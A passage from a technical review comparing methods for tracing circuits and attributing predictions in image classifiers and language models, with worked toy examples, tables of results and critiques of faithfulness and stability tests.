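where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and y is the output. It estimates how much the output would change if the neuron went to zero, and one forward and one backward pass give it for every neuron at once. The other version uses integrated gradients: it replaces the gradient with its average as the layer's activations rise together from zero to their actual values, which takes 50 steps. The scores in a layer then add up to the total effect of setting that layer to zero. Both versions rank the neurons of all layers together and keep, say, the top 10%.

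The formula always gives a silent neuron a contribution of zero, so neither version can select one, and the count of silent neurons isn't independent evidence for the method. Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximise the output using only the selected neurons, and judged them by eye. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the neurons excluded, the contribution rules produced recognisable figs and most of the pruning rules produced something like noise. The exception was distillation guided routing that started with open gates.

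The contribution rules still give no credit for keeping a harmful neuron silent. They also score neurons instead of connections, so they don't identify which parent matters to which child. Żukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, say that earlier circuit methods for vision models similarly identify important neurons or features without modelling the connections between them. They test connections directly in vision transformers by keeping the normal signals on the connections in a candidate circuit and replacing the signals on all the others with those from a version of the image with the object painted out.

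### Scoring a connection by its gradient

Rajaram and colleagues do score connections. For a parent m and a child n in the next layer, the score is

|aₘ| × ∂‖aₙ‖/∂aₘ,

averaged over a set of images, where ‖aₙ‖ is the overall size of the child's activation map (the square root of the sum of the squares). If the child is a single active neuron, the gradient is just the weight, so the score is the response again. The four parents would score 1.0, −1.0, 0 and 1.2.

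For channels, the score differs usefully from the response because the gradient of ‖aₙ‖ is zero wherever the child is inactive and largest where the child is most active. In the example with P and Q, the child's activations are 1 0 / 0 2, and summing the scores over all positions gives P about 2.7 and Q about 2.2. P's response of 5 doesn't count, because the child's activation is zero at that position. The two parents are almost equally important by this measure, whereas Hohman and colleagues' maximum gives P 5 and Q 2.

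The search keeps a fixed number k of channels in every layer. It starts from an initial selection, then sweeps back and forth through the layers, each time choosing the channels with the highest total connection scores to the channels already selected in the neighbouring layer. It stops when the selection no longer changes. As in Summit, the class affects the result only through the choice of images. Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the number of channels in advance, whether or not it is the same in every layer, is a limitation.

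*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a related method that starts from one chosen channel. It scores the individual filters that lead to the channel and keeps enough of them to approximately reproduce its map. This method suits someone who wants to know how a particular child works, regardless of its effect on the class.

Rajaram and colleagues tested their circuits on a network whose concepts they knew. They made composite pictures, such as a tabby cat next to pyjamas, and trained InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such pairs. They used 25 images to find a circuit for one concept, then cut the connections between the circuit's first two layers, leaving all other signals unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply on the classes that contained the concept and rose slightly on the others. Cutting the same number of the most active neurons also lowered accuracy, but much less.

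With the sports car circuit cut, the network was given an image of a sports car next to a loafer and assigned roughly equal probability to every class with a loafer in it. These predictions are much better evidence than a fall in accuracy alone, because they suggest that the cut removed one concept and left the other intact.

Rajaram and colleagues also tried to correct a fault in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP often classifies a picture by the words written in it instead of the object it shows. On pictures of red and green traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them, its accuracy was 3%. They found a circuit for text and removed it, cutting 6% of the connections in one layer, and accuracy rose to 87%. They had tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes and don't explain how they chose the layer and size behind this figure, so 87% may be somewhat optimistic.

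### Zeroing a parent and watching the next layer

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) scores connections by setting one parent to zero and measuring how far each child's activation falls. If a child's activation rises instead, the score is zero.

In the four-parent example, removing the first parent lowers the child's activation by 1.0 and removing the fourth lowers it by 1.2. These drops equal the parents' responses, because a child that stays active loses only that parent's contribution. The two measures differ when the child switches off. If the bias were −0.5 instead of 0.1, the child's activation would be 0.7, and removing either parent would reduce it to zero. Both parents would then score 0.7, even though their responses differ. The measures can also differ in the ResNets, where the "next layer" is a block of several convolutions, so zeroing a channel has indirect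 effects that a single response misses.

Kwon and colleagues work forward from parents to children, starting from channels whose activation on the image ranks in the top 1% across a large set of images. From each one, they follow connections with unusually large falls if the parent and child also tend to respond most strongly to the same images. They repeat this until no connection qualifies. Each starting channel gives its own circuit, so one photograph of a scoreboard produced 17, including one each for the sky, flags and a clock.

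To test the circuits, they removed all the circuits' neurons. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons chosen either at random or from outside the circuits. The table shows the average logits over 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
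| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.35 for random neurons and 1.6 for neurons outside the circuits. (Kwon and colleagues give 1.74 for the last figure, which doesn't match their own rows, and their text calls the falls percentage points although they are logits.)

These are large differences, but the comparison has no control in which the most active neurons are removed. The circuits begin with unusually active channels, and Rajaram and colleagues found that removing the most active neurons does considerable damage, so some of the 8.6 may come from that. Removing an equal number of neurons outside the circuits also doesn't test whether the circuits could do the job on their own.

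In a separate test on the last block of ResNet-50, Kwon and colleagues removed and restored connections in order of score. Rajaram and colleagues' gradient score produced slightly steeper curves than Kwon and colleagues' own score, so intervening did not rank the connections better in this test.

They also used the circuits to examine a mistake by ResNet50, which had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Turning off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the schipperke logit, and so did doubling the signal in a circuit related to the dog. Ahmad and colleagues' maps of the misclassified goose needed the same kind of check.

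### Contribution against intervention

The two approaches can give different results for the second pixel of the toy network. Suppose the parents are the two pixels, the children are A, B and C, and we want to explain the cat logit of 5 on the first cat image.

With θ = 0.7, the effective path keeps both A and B, which send 3 and 2 to the cat output. It then keeps the first pixel as A's parent and the second pixel as B's parent, because the second pixel sends B a response of 2. But Algorithm 1 would classify the second pixel as harmful because it also suppresses A.

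| Measure | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Effective path with θ = 0.7 | kept | kept |
| Activation times gradient | 7 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.7 | −1.7 |
| Fall in the cat logit when removed | 6 | −1 |

The gradient measures get the signs right because they track each pixel's effect through to the output. They overestimate the first pixel's effect because A switches off halfway through the pixel's removal, and the gradient doesn't account for this. Khakzar and colleagues' simpler contribution measure also drops the sign, so the second pixel would score 1 and could still be selected.

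A rule that intervenes can still go wrong if it measures the effect in the wrong place. Setting the second pixel to zero lowers B and raises A. Kwon and colleagues' rule sets the rise to zero and keeps the connection to B, as the effective path does. The disagreement therefore depends less on whether a rule intervenes than on whether it measures the effect at the next layer or at the output. For connections from the last hidden layer, the next layer is the output, so the two measurements are the same.

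Both answers are correct, because the second pixel activates B and also lowers the cat logit. Understanding how B works requires looking at its response to the pixel, whereas the pixel's effect on the output shows what the classification depends on.

Ahmad and colleagues select parents by the effect and score children by the response. If the first pixel is critical and the second is harmful, B's score is 1, the response from the first pixel alone. This score is misleading as a description of B because it leaves out the response of 2 that does most to activate B.

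The usual argument for contribution rules is that they require less computation. Summit and the effective path need one ordinary run of the network per image, although they must then process the individual responses. The simpler gradient contribution adds one backward pass. Algorithm 1 needs an altered run for every node, which means 226 runs per image in LeNet.

In practice the gap in running time can be small. Qiu and colleagues report about 1.4 seconds to extract one image's path from AlexNet and 68 seconds from ResNet-50. Ahmad and colleagues' search of ResNet50V2 works out at about 104 seconds per image. The comparison is rough because the hardware may differ, and because Qiu and colleagues trace every position separately while Ahmad and colleagues remove whole channels. Still, a rule that needs only one forward pass can be slow if it has to sort millions of responses afterwards.

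Researchers who study language models have faced the same choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) recounts how they turned to attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many interventions from gradients, because methods based on interventions scaled poorly. In some comparisons, the estimates did better than an automated search that intervenes on each connection. For image classifiers, a sensible compromise would be to rank all the nodes by activation times gradient, then intervene on the highest-ranked ones and any near the threshold, with a separate test for silent nodes.

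The table compares the rules, with Algorithm 1 first.

| Rule | What a node is | Score | What it keeps | Result for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | A neuron or a channel | Change in the class logit when the parent's connections to the targets go | Parents with a significant fall | One class |
| Effective path | A neuron, or one position in a channel | Response | The fewest parents that reach a share θ of the child's value | One image, or a class by union |
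| Critical decision path | A neuron | Relevance, a share of the class logit | The top neurons in each layer, up to a share α of the logit | One image, or a cluster within a class |
| Summit | A channel | Highest value of the response map | Five parents per child and image, then the top channels by PageRank | One class |
| Critical pathway | A neuron | Activation times gradient, or integrated gradients | The top share of the whole network | One image |
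| Cross-layer attribution (Rajaram and colleagues' score) | A channel | Parent's activation times the gradient of the child's size | The top k channels in each layer | A set of images |
| Granular concept circuit | A channel | Fall in the child's activation when the parent is zero | Unusually large falls between channels that respond to the same images | One image or several |

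## Following whole paths instead of one layer of parents

Equation 3 doesn't account for how signals reached the parents or how the child's signal affects later layers. If training had given node A in the toy network a weight of 30 to the cat output instead of 3, A would add 30 to the cat logit instead of 3, but the first pixel would still be A's only critical parent and A's score would still be 2.

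Activation times gradient accounts for the later layers but gives only a net effect. On the first cat image, it gives the second pixel −1, which combines the pixel's opposite effects through A and B. To separate them, we have to follow each path from the pixel to the output.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients from pixels to hidden nodes. They start from a baseline, such as a black image, and change it in small steps into the actual image. At each step, they multiply the change in a node's activation by the gradient of the output at that node. The total over all steps is the node's conductance:

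Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα,

where h is the node's activation, y is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. On the first cat image, A rises from 0 to 1 and B from 0 to 2, so their conductances are 3 and 2. These add up to 5, which is how much the cat logit rises from the black image. The conductances in a layer always add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness.

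Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote conductance as a sum over pixels, which was so slow to compute that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that this sum equals the simpler form above, which needs only one backward pass per step for all the nodes together.

Following the whole line from the baseline avoids two errors that activation times gradient can make. If a node has the value 2 but the next layer caps its signal at 1, the gradient is zero and so is the score, even though the node produced the entire output of 1. If the next layer instead passes on only the part above 1, a node with the value 1.1 scores 1.1 for an output of 0.1. Conductance gives 1 and 0.1. (The paper's printed versions of these examples contain slips: a maximum where the numbers need a minimum, and an input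 just below the threshold instead of just above it.)

The experimental results are more mixed. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested each measure on an Inception network with 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they removed the measure's ten highest-ranked channels one at a time and correlated the channels' scores with the resulting drops in the logit. The correlation was 0.07 for activation alone, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They argue that the test favours activation times gradient because removing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient. That is fair, but the same similarity makes activation times gradient the better predictor of the effects of removals like those in Algorithm 1.

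Conductance did better than activation times gradient at picking channels for a new classifier. Across four sets of five classes, a simple classifier using five channels from each class's ranking was 68.9% accurate with conductance rankings and 56.9% accurate with activation times gradient rankings. With twenty channels from each ranking, the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 87.8% and 84.4%.

### The contribution of one path

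Conductance still gives each node a single net number. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) points out that the calculation also works for a sequence of nodes in several layers. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, build a method on this idea. For a path that runs from a pixel x through nodes with activations a₁ to aₙ and on to the output y, the contribution is

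C = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂aₙ) × … × (∂a₂/∂a₁) × (∂a₁/∂x) × (dx/dα) dα.

In a ReLU network, the gradient from a parent to a child is the connecting weight when the child is active and zero otherwise. A path's contribution is therefore the product of its weights, the change in the pixel, and the share of the line on which every hidden node in the path is active. The table shows this calculation for the first cat image with a black baseline.

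| Path to the cat output | Product of weights | Change in pixel | Share of line active | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel through A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Second pixel through A | −3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| First pixel through B | 0.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Second pixel through B | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| First pixel through C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second pixel through C | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B is active on only the last two thirds of the line because its bias of −1 keeps it at zero before that. The second pixel contributes −3 through A and 1.33 through B, so this table shows both of the results that the effective path and Algorithm 1 gave separately.

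The paths through a hidden node add up to its conductance, which here is 3 for A and 2 for B. The paths from a pixel add up to its integrated gradient, which is 6.67 for the first pixel and −1.67 for the second. All the paths together add up to 5. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for any group of paths, however finely you divide it, and call the property hierarchical completeness. The proof is short because a gradient is already a sum over paths by the chain rule. Completeness guarantees that nothing is missing from the total, but other ways of dividing the output could have the same property.

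Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is equivalent to the "influence paths" that Lu and others used in 2020 to study a language model. They add the comparison of cancellation at different levels and a way to find the strongest paths.

The paths through C contribute nothing because C is inactive on the whole line, so the first pixel again gets no credit for keeping C inactive. If the line instead starts from a baseline with pixels of 0 and 1, C is active for the first half, and the first pixel gets a credit of 2 for switching it off. A well-chosen baseline can therefore reveal an inactive node that Algorithm 1 never targets, but the analyst has to know which baseline to try.

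### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Liu and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a network that has inputs a and b, one hidden node c = ab, and the output d = a + b − c. When each input is either 0 or 2, the network works as an exclusive-or, because d is 2 if exactly one input is 2 and 0 otherwise.

Each input reaches d directly and also through c. With a baseline of zero, the gradient of c with respect to a grows steadily from 0 to b, so it averages b/2. The path from a through c therefore contributes −ab/2, and the direct path contributes a. If both inputs are 2, a contributes 2 directly and −2 through c, so its conductance is zero even though both of its paths are strong.

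The zero is an average of two opposite effects. When b is 0, switching a from 0 to 2 raises d from 0 to 2. When b is 2, the same switch lowers d from 2 to 0. Algorithm 1 removes one node from an otherwise intact network, so it would measure only the decrease and list a as harmful. But if both inputs are 1, removing a leaves d at 1, so Algorithm 1 would find no effect, even though a's conductance is 0.5.

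The same difference appears when we remove paths instead of nodes. Path patching gives one path the baseline input and the other paths the real input.

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | a | a | a |
| a through c to d | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 |
| b through c to d | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 |
| b to d | b | b | b |
| Sum | a + b − ab | a + b − 2ab | a + b |

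Removing one path at a time counts the product twice, while keeping only one path at a time leaves it out. The path contributions split the product evenly and add up to d. In this network they equal the Shapley values, which average a path's effect over every combination of the other paths being present or absent. Liu and colleagues say path contributions and Shapley values need not be equal in general.

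### An active neuron with little net effect

The same kind of cancellation occurs in a network trained on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. One neuron in the first hidden layer is often active on images of threes but has almost no net effect on the logit for 3. Conductance doesn't show whether the neuron's paths to that logit are all weak or whether strong paths cancel.

The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 onward paths to that logit. Their positive and negative contributions nearly canceled, although each total was about as large as in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect on another logit.

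Liu and colleagues chose this neuron because its activation was a poor guide to its contribution, so it isn't typical. They therefore also examined every neuron in its layer, for every combination of digit and logit, in three networks trained from different random weights. They divided the gross contribution (the sum of the parts' absolute values) by the net contribution. This ratio was roughly three times as large for whole paths as for the neurons' connections to the next layer. Splitting a total more finely can never reduce the gross contribution, so only the size of the increase is informative.

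They also checked the sums for each combination of digit and logit by replacing the input to all the neuron's positive paths at once, then doing the same for the negative paths. The changes in the logit closely matched the total contributions. Replacing the black baseline with a grey image, a white image or the average digit left the strongest paths largely the same, with overlaps generally above 80%.

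Whether a cancelled neuron belongs in an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. The neuron barely changes the logit for 3 on these images, so a list of nodes the prediction depends on can leave it out. But someone who plans to edit the network needs to know about it, because weakening one of its children could leave the opposing signal uncancelled.

### Searching for the strongest paths

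The number of paths multiplies with every layer. A network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths from an MNIST image to one output, far too many to list. Liu and colleagues find the largest ones without listing the rest:

1. They work backward from the output and calculate, for each node and each step along the line from the baseline, the largest product of gradients that any onward path could have.
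2. They build paths forward from the pixels. For each unfinished path, these products give an upper limit on the contribution of any way to complete it.
3. They always extend the path with the highest limit. When a finished path reaches the top of the queue, no other path can beat it, so they record it and continue.

In the toy network, the limit is 6 for paths from the first pixel and 3 for paths from the second. The search extends the first pixel to A, finds a contribution of exactly 6, and can return that path without extending the second pixel.

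On a laptop, the search found the 100,000 strongest paths in the 12-layer network in 11 minutes. The search isn't guaranteed to stay fast, and this run needed up to 80 GB of memory on a machine with 36 GB. For GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards, the gradients between one pair of layers would take 2.5 TB.

Liu and colleagues also measured how many paths account for half of the output. In the three-layer network, less than 0.1% of the paths were enough, compared with about 1% of the connections in a layer or nearly 10% of the neurons. They conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths. This is true of the percentages, but the network has 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is 1.6 million of them, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons, few enough for a person to inspect.

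Liu and colleagues also tried to collect the strongest paths with a beam search, which keeps only the most important connections or neurons as it moves through the layers. To find all the paths they wanted, they had to list about 100 times as many paths when selecting connections and about 10,000 times as many when selecting neurons. Many of the strongest paths must therefore pass through nodes that look unimportant by their net contribution. Algorithm 1 uses a different test, but it also selects nodes one layer at a time by their net effect, so it probably misses such paths too.

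There is less evidence at the scale of ImageNet. Liu and colleagues analysed ViT-B/16, a vision transformer whose blocks each have 12 attention heads. They studied two blocks at a time. A signal can pass through one of the heads in each block or bypass them all, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 routes. For photographs of pill bottles, routes through a head in both block 3 and block 9 made positive and negative contributions with a small sum, while routes through a head in only one of these blocks contributed most. For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from the route that bypassed the heads in both.

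These results cover four classes with 50 images each. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know what any route represents. They report running the search for the strongest paths only on MNIST networks. The only convolutional network in the paper is a small model of a mouse retina with two layers of 16 channels each, and they tracked all 256 channel pairs in it. Across 36 cells, the gross contribution was 2.7 to 12.8 times the net output. They don't test the method on the ResNets that Ahmad and colleagues used.

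### A linear model for a chosen path

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) use paths without a baseline in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*. Once we know which ReLUs are active on an image, the network is a linear function of the pixels. Lim and colleagues pick a connected set of hidden nodes and build a linear function from those nodes alone, by multiplying the weights along each path through the set and adding the products.

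In the paper's small example, the full function at one input point is y = 5 − 2x₁. The second variable, x₂, cancels out because the function adds it through one hidden node and subtracts it through another. With only the first of these nodes, the function is y = 1 − x₁ + x₂, so x₂ appears to be evidence for the predicted class.

Lim and colleagues call this explanation more consistent because it leaves out a node that counts toward the opposite class. But their path search keeps only nodes that favour the target class, so evidence from opposing nodes cannot appear. Dropping harmful parents from equation 3 has the same effect.

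### Attribution graphs in language models

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic follow signals through language models. A neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers first replace the neurons with more interpretable units called features.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They then substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers to get a replacement model.

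For a given prompt, they also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors at the values they had in the original model, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. Each feature's pre-activation is then a linear function of the earlier features. The connection from a source s to a target t, which they call an edge, has the value

A = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the connecting weight. This has the same form as a parent's response, but the terms refer to different things.

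| Term | Parent's response in equation 3 | Edge in an attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Neuron or channel in the layer before | Feature in any earlier layer, token or correction |
| Activation | From the original network | From the transcoder |
| Weight | One trained weight or filter, the same for every image | Sum over all linear routes between two features, fixed for one prompt |
| Sum over all senders | Pre-activation minus the bias | Pre-activation of the feature |

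A single edge therefore says no more about distant causes than a single response does. To follow paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They put these numbers in a matrix M and calculate

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. M² covers all paths of two edges, M³ all paths of three, and so on, so each entry of B adds up every path between two nodes.

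Because the edges lose their signs, opposing paths add up instead of cancelling. In the toy network, ignoring B's bias, the second pixel would get 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 47% of the influence on the cat logit, even though its net effect is negative. This measure is useful for deciding which nodes to keep, because a node with strong opposing effects stays in the graph, but we still need the signed edges to see what that node does.

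Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence over many steps predicts the effect of removing it. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of a removal. Influence also predicted the change in the model's output much better than the feature's direct edge to the output or the size of its activation did. This is good evidence for following paths, at least in language models.

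One of their graphs shows why an 18-layer model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "basketball". One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts at the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but affected the other path much less. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library for computing such graphs.

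### Leaf nodes and reconstruction error

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier built linear graphs for GPT-2 Small with a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. They proved a result similar to completeness, that the attributions of all the leaves (nodes with no incoming edges) add up to the output node's activation. A node's attribution is its activation times the gradient of the chosen output. They proved this by replacing each active node with the sum of its incoming signals, then doing the same for the nodes that sent them, until only leaves remained.

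Unlike path contribution, this needs no baseline or averaging, but the biases have to count as leaves. In the toy network, the two pixels have attributions of 7 and −1, which add up to 6. B's bias contributes the remaining −1.

Ge and colleagues prune the graph with a method they call hierarchical attribution. It works backward from the output and discards nodes whose attribution is below a threshold as it goes, so nodes closer to the input get no credit for signals that pass through a discarded node. On 20 prompts that require the model to identify a name, the method recovered more of the logit than discarding the same number of nodes after a full backward pass.

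The threshold is positive, so the method also discards every node that lowers the output, and such nodes can have large effects. In a separate analysis, Ge and colleagues studied a feature that is active inside square brackets. After an inner pair of brackets had closed, a feature for opening brackets contributed 314% of the in-bracket feature's activation, and a feature for closing brackets accounted for most of the suppression.

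Making these graphs linear introduces reconstruction error. Ge and colleagues' transcoders account for between 73% and 94% of the variation in the MLP outputs, depending on the layer. The rest appears in the graph as error leaves, which make the sum exact but have no interpretation. Ge and colleagues remove these leaves before searching for a circuit, although they acknowledge that the errors seem to help the model perform.

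Ameisen and colleagues keep the errors in the graph as error nodes. Their largest transcoders had a normalised error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Small errors can build up over many layers. Without corrections, the 18-layer replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The corrections remove this gap for the prompt under study, but a path that reaches an error node ends there. On a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes for the disguised text were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

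The paths also depend on the choice of replacement. For one prompt on the same underlying model, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Freezing attention also leaves steps out of the graph. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the letter "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but did not show how the model arrived at 1945 as the correct answer. Equation 3 avoids these problems because it uses the network's own nodes and weights, although those nodes may be harder to interpret.

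## Testing the maps by removing image regions and adding noise

A map computed from the network's own nodes and weights may still not mark the regions the network relied on. To test their maps' faithfulness, Ahmad and colleagues removed the regions that a map ranks highest and measured how fast the class probability fell. To test stability, they added noise to the image and measured how much the map changed.

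### Removing regions in order of salience

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, designed the first test, whose name stands for iterative removal of features. They remove whole regions because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so deleting a single pixel rarely matters. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
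2. Average the absolute values of the saliency map within each segment and rank the segments from highest to lowest.
3. Replace the top segment with a flat colour and record the class probability. Then replace the second segment as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Divide each probability by the probability for the intact image and plot the results against the share of segments removed. The score is the area over this curve, averaged over many images.

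Suppose an image has three segments and the class probability falls from 0.8 to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08 as they are removed. The relative probabilities are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trapezoidal rule gives areas of 0.8, 0.45 and 0.2 under the three parts of the curve, which total 1.45. Dividing by three scales this to about 0.48 out of 1, so the area over the curve is about 0.52. If another map ranks the same segments in reverse and the relative probabilities are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, its area over the curve is about 0.32.

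IROF depends only on the order of the segments, so a map with segment averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets the same score as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 for the same segments. Because IROF uses absolute values, a segment with a value of −2 throughout ranks above one with +1, even if the negative value marks evidence against the class. Rieger and Hansen kept only positive values in their ImageNet tests and report that this made a negligible difference.

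Rieger and Hansen fill the segments with the average colour of the whole dataset, while Ahmad and colleagues fill each segment with its own average colour. The second method changes the image much less, because the pixels in a segment already have similar colours. Even after the last step, a large object may still be recognisable in the resulting mosaic.

This may be one reason Ahmad and colleagues' ImageNet scores look low. The axis of their chart stops at 60 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while every saliency method in Rieger and Hansen's ImageNet tests scored above 66. But the networks also differ, and Ahmad and colleagues don't give the number of segments they used.

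### Measuring how much noise changes a map

The stability test is the local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed and also used in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). It is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

Here x is the image, x′ is a slightly altered copy, s is the method that makes the map, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance. A lower value means a more stable map.

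For example, the toy network's gradient map for the cat logit is 3.5 and −1 when the pixels are 1.05 and 1. If the pixels change to 1 and 1.05, node A switches off and node C switches on, so the map becomes 2.5 and 0. The map moves by 1.41 and the image by 0.071, a ratio of 20, while the cat logit only falls from 1.675 to 1.5.

Ahmad and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each image and kept the largest ratio. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with both parameters, the mean and the spread, set to 0.1, so the copies are slightly brighter on average. They measured the distance between images on the raw pixels. (The original formula also allows a distance between higher-level features.)

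Ten random copies are a weak substitute for the worst case in the formula. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst case with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next alteration to try. In an image with thousands of pixels, random noise is very unlikely to produce the most damaging alteration, so the largest of ten ratios mostly reflects how a map responds to typical noise. Ahmad and colleagues also don't mention checking that the network's predictions stayed the same, and a map should change if the prediction does.

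The estimate also depends on the scale of the map's values. Dividing every value by ten divides the estimate by ten without changing how the map looks. Equation 3 divides by the number of parents, and excitation backprop spreads a total of 1 over the whole map, so both can produce small estimates for reasons unrelated to stability. In a similar test, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* by first scaling every map to the same overall magnitude.

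Ahmad and colleagues don't say whether they did this, and their charts suggest they didn't. With their settings, the noise moves a 28 × 28 MNIST image by a distance of about 4. Two maps of that size with values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 28, so the estimate couldn't be much above 7. The axis of their MNIST chart goes up to 1,000, so either the maps were on different scales or the calculation differed from the formula.

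### The results

Ahmad and colleagues ran the comparison with LeNet on MNIST, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and four networks on ImageNet: ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and the small ConvNeXt. The ImageNet tests used only ten of the thousand classes. The baselines were the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (a relative of integrated gradients), DeconvNet and excitation backprop. They added occlusion for the two smaller datasets. For ImageNet, they instead added guided backpropagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image.

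| Test | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Causal maps the most stable | Causal maps the most stable |
| IROF | Causal maps on par with excitation backprop, ahead of the rest | All methods comparable |

Ahmad and colleagues show all the results in bar charts, with no table of values, so readers can't calculate how large the differences are. The stability charts have logarithmic axes, so a small gap between bars can represent a large ratio. They call their method's lead in stability significant but report no statistical test for it.

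They conclude that their method is the only one with both the highest stability and faithfulness, but the ImageNet results support only a tie on faithfulness. In the preprint, they are more cautious about the smaller datasets too, and mention a small margin between the medians of their method and excitation backprop.

Ahmad and colleagues also note that ConvNeXt comes out as more trustworthy than the other networks under every method. This reads too much into IROF, because the score also depends on how easily a network's confidence drops when parts of the image are removed. When Rieger and Hansen removed segments in random order, the score was 50.1 for one network and 68.4 for another. Every method will tend to score higher on a network whose confidence drops easily, so the matching results aren't independent evidence that the network is more trustworthy.

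### Stability or low resolution?

The stability result is the strongest in the comparison, but it doesn't show that choosing parents by intervention makes maps better. A constant map would have a Lipschitz estimate of zero, the best possible score.

Resolution is another possible explanation. Ahmad and colleagues take their maps from the last convolutional layer, which has 7 × 7 cells in ResNet18, while an input gradient has a value for every pixel. White noise changes each pixel independently, and a cell that combines many pixels averages much of it out. If noise adds an independent error to each pixel of a gradient map, averaging the map over 32 × 32 blocks makes the typical error 32 times smaller. Real errors are not fully independent, so the reduction would be smaller, but simply blurring the gradient map would achieve some of it.

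The distance between two maps also depends on their size. Copying each of the 49 cells into a 32 × 32 block multiplies the distance by 32. Ahmad and colleagues don't say whether they measured the distance before or after upsampling. If they measured it before, their method had a large advantage over methods with full-size maps.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) makes a general version of this objection. A method that starts from the last convolutional layer explains only the end of the network, which is easier than explaining all of it. Rao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier layers as preprocessing and apply every method at the same layer. The differences between some methods then nearly disappear. Smoothing alone also made the maps from integrated gradients much better at locating objects in some networks.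 These tests measured localisation rather than stability, but in either kind of test, an effect of the map's resolution could easily be mistaken for an effect of the method.

The best control would change only the choice of nodes in Ahmad and colleagues' method. They could compute equation 3 at the same layer with the critical nodes, with all the nodes, and with as many random nodes as there are critical ones, and scale the maps in the same way. The maps would have the same resolution, so any remaining difference in stability would come from the choice of nodes. A second control would shrink the baseline maps to 7 × 7 and upsample them like the causal maps. If the stability gap disappeared in both comparisons, the causal search would not be the cause of it.

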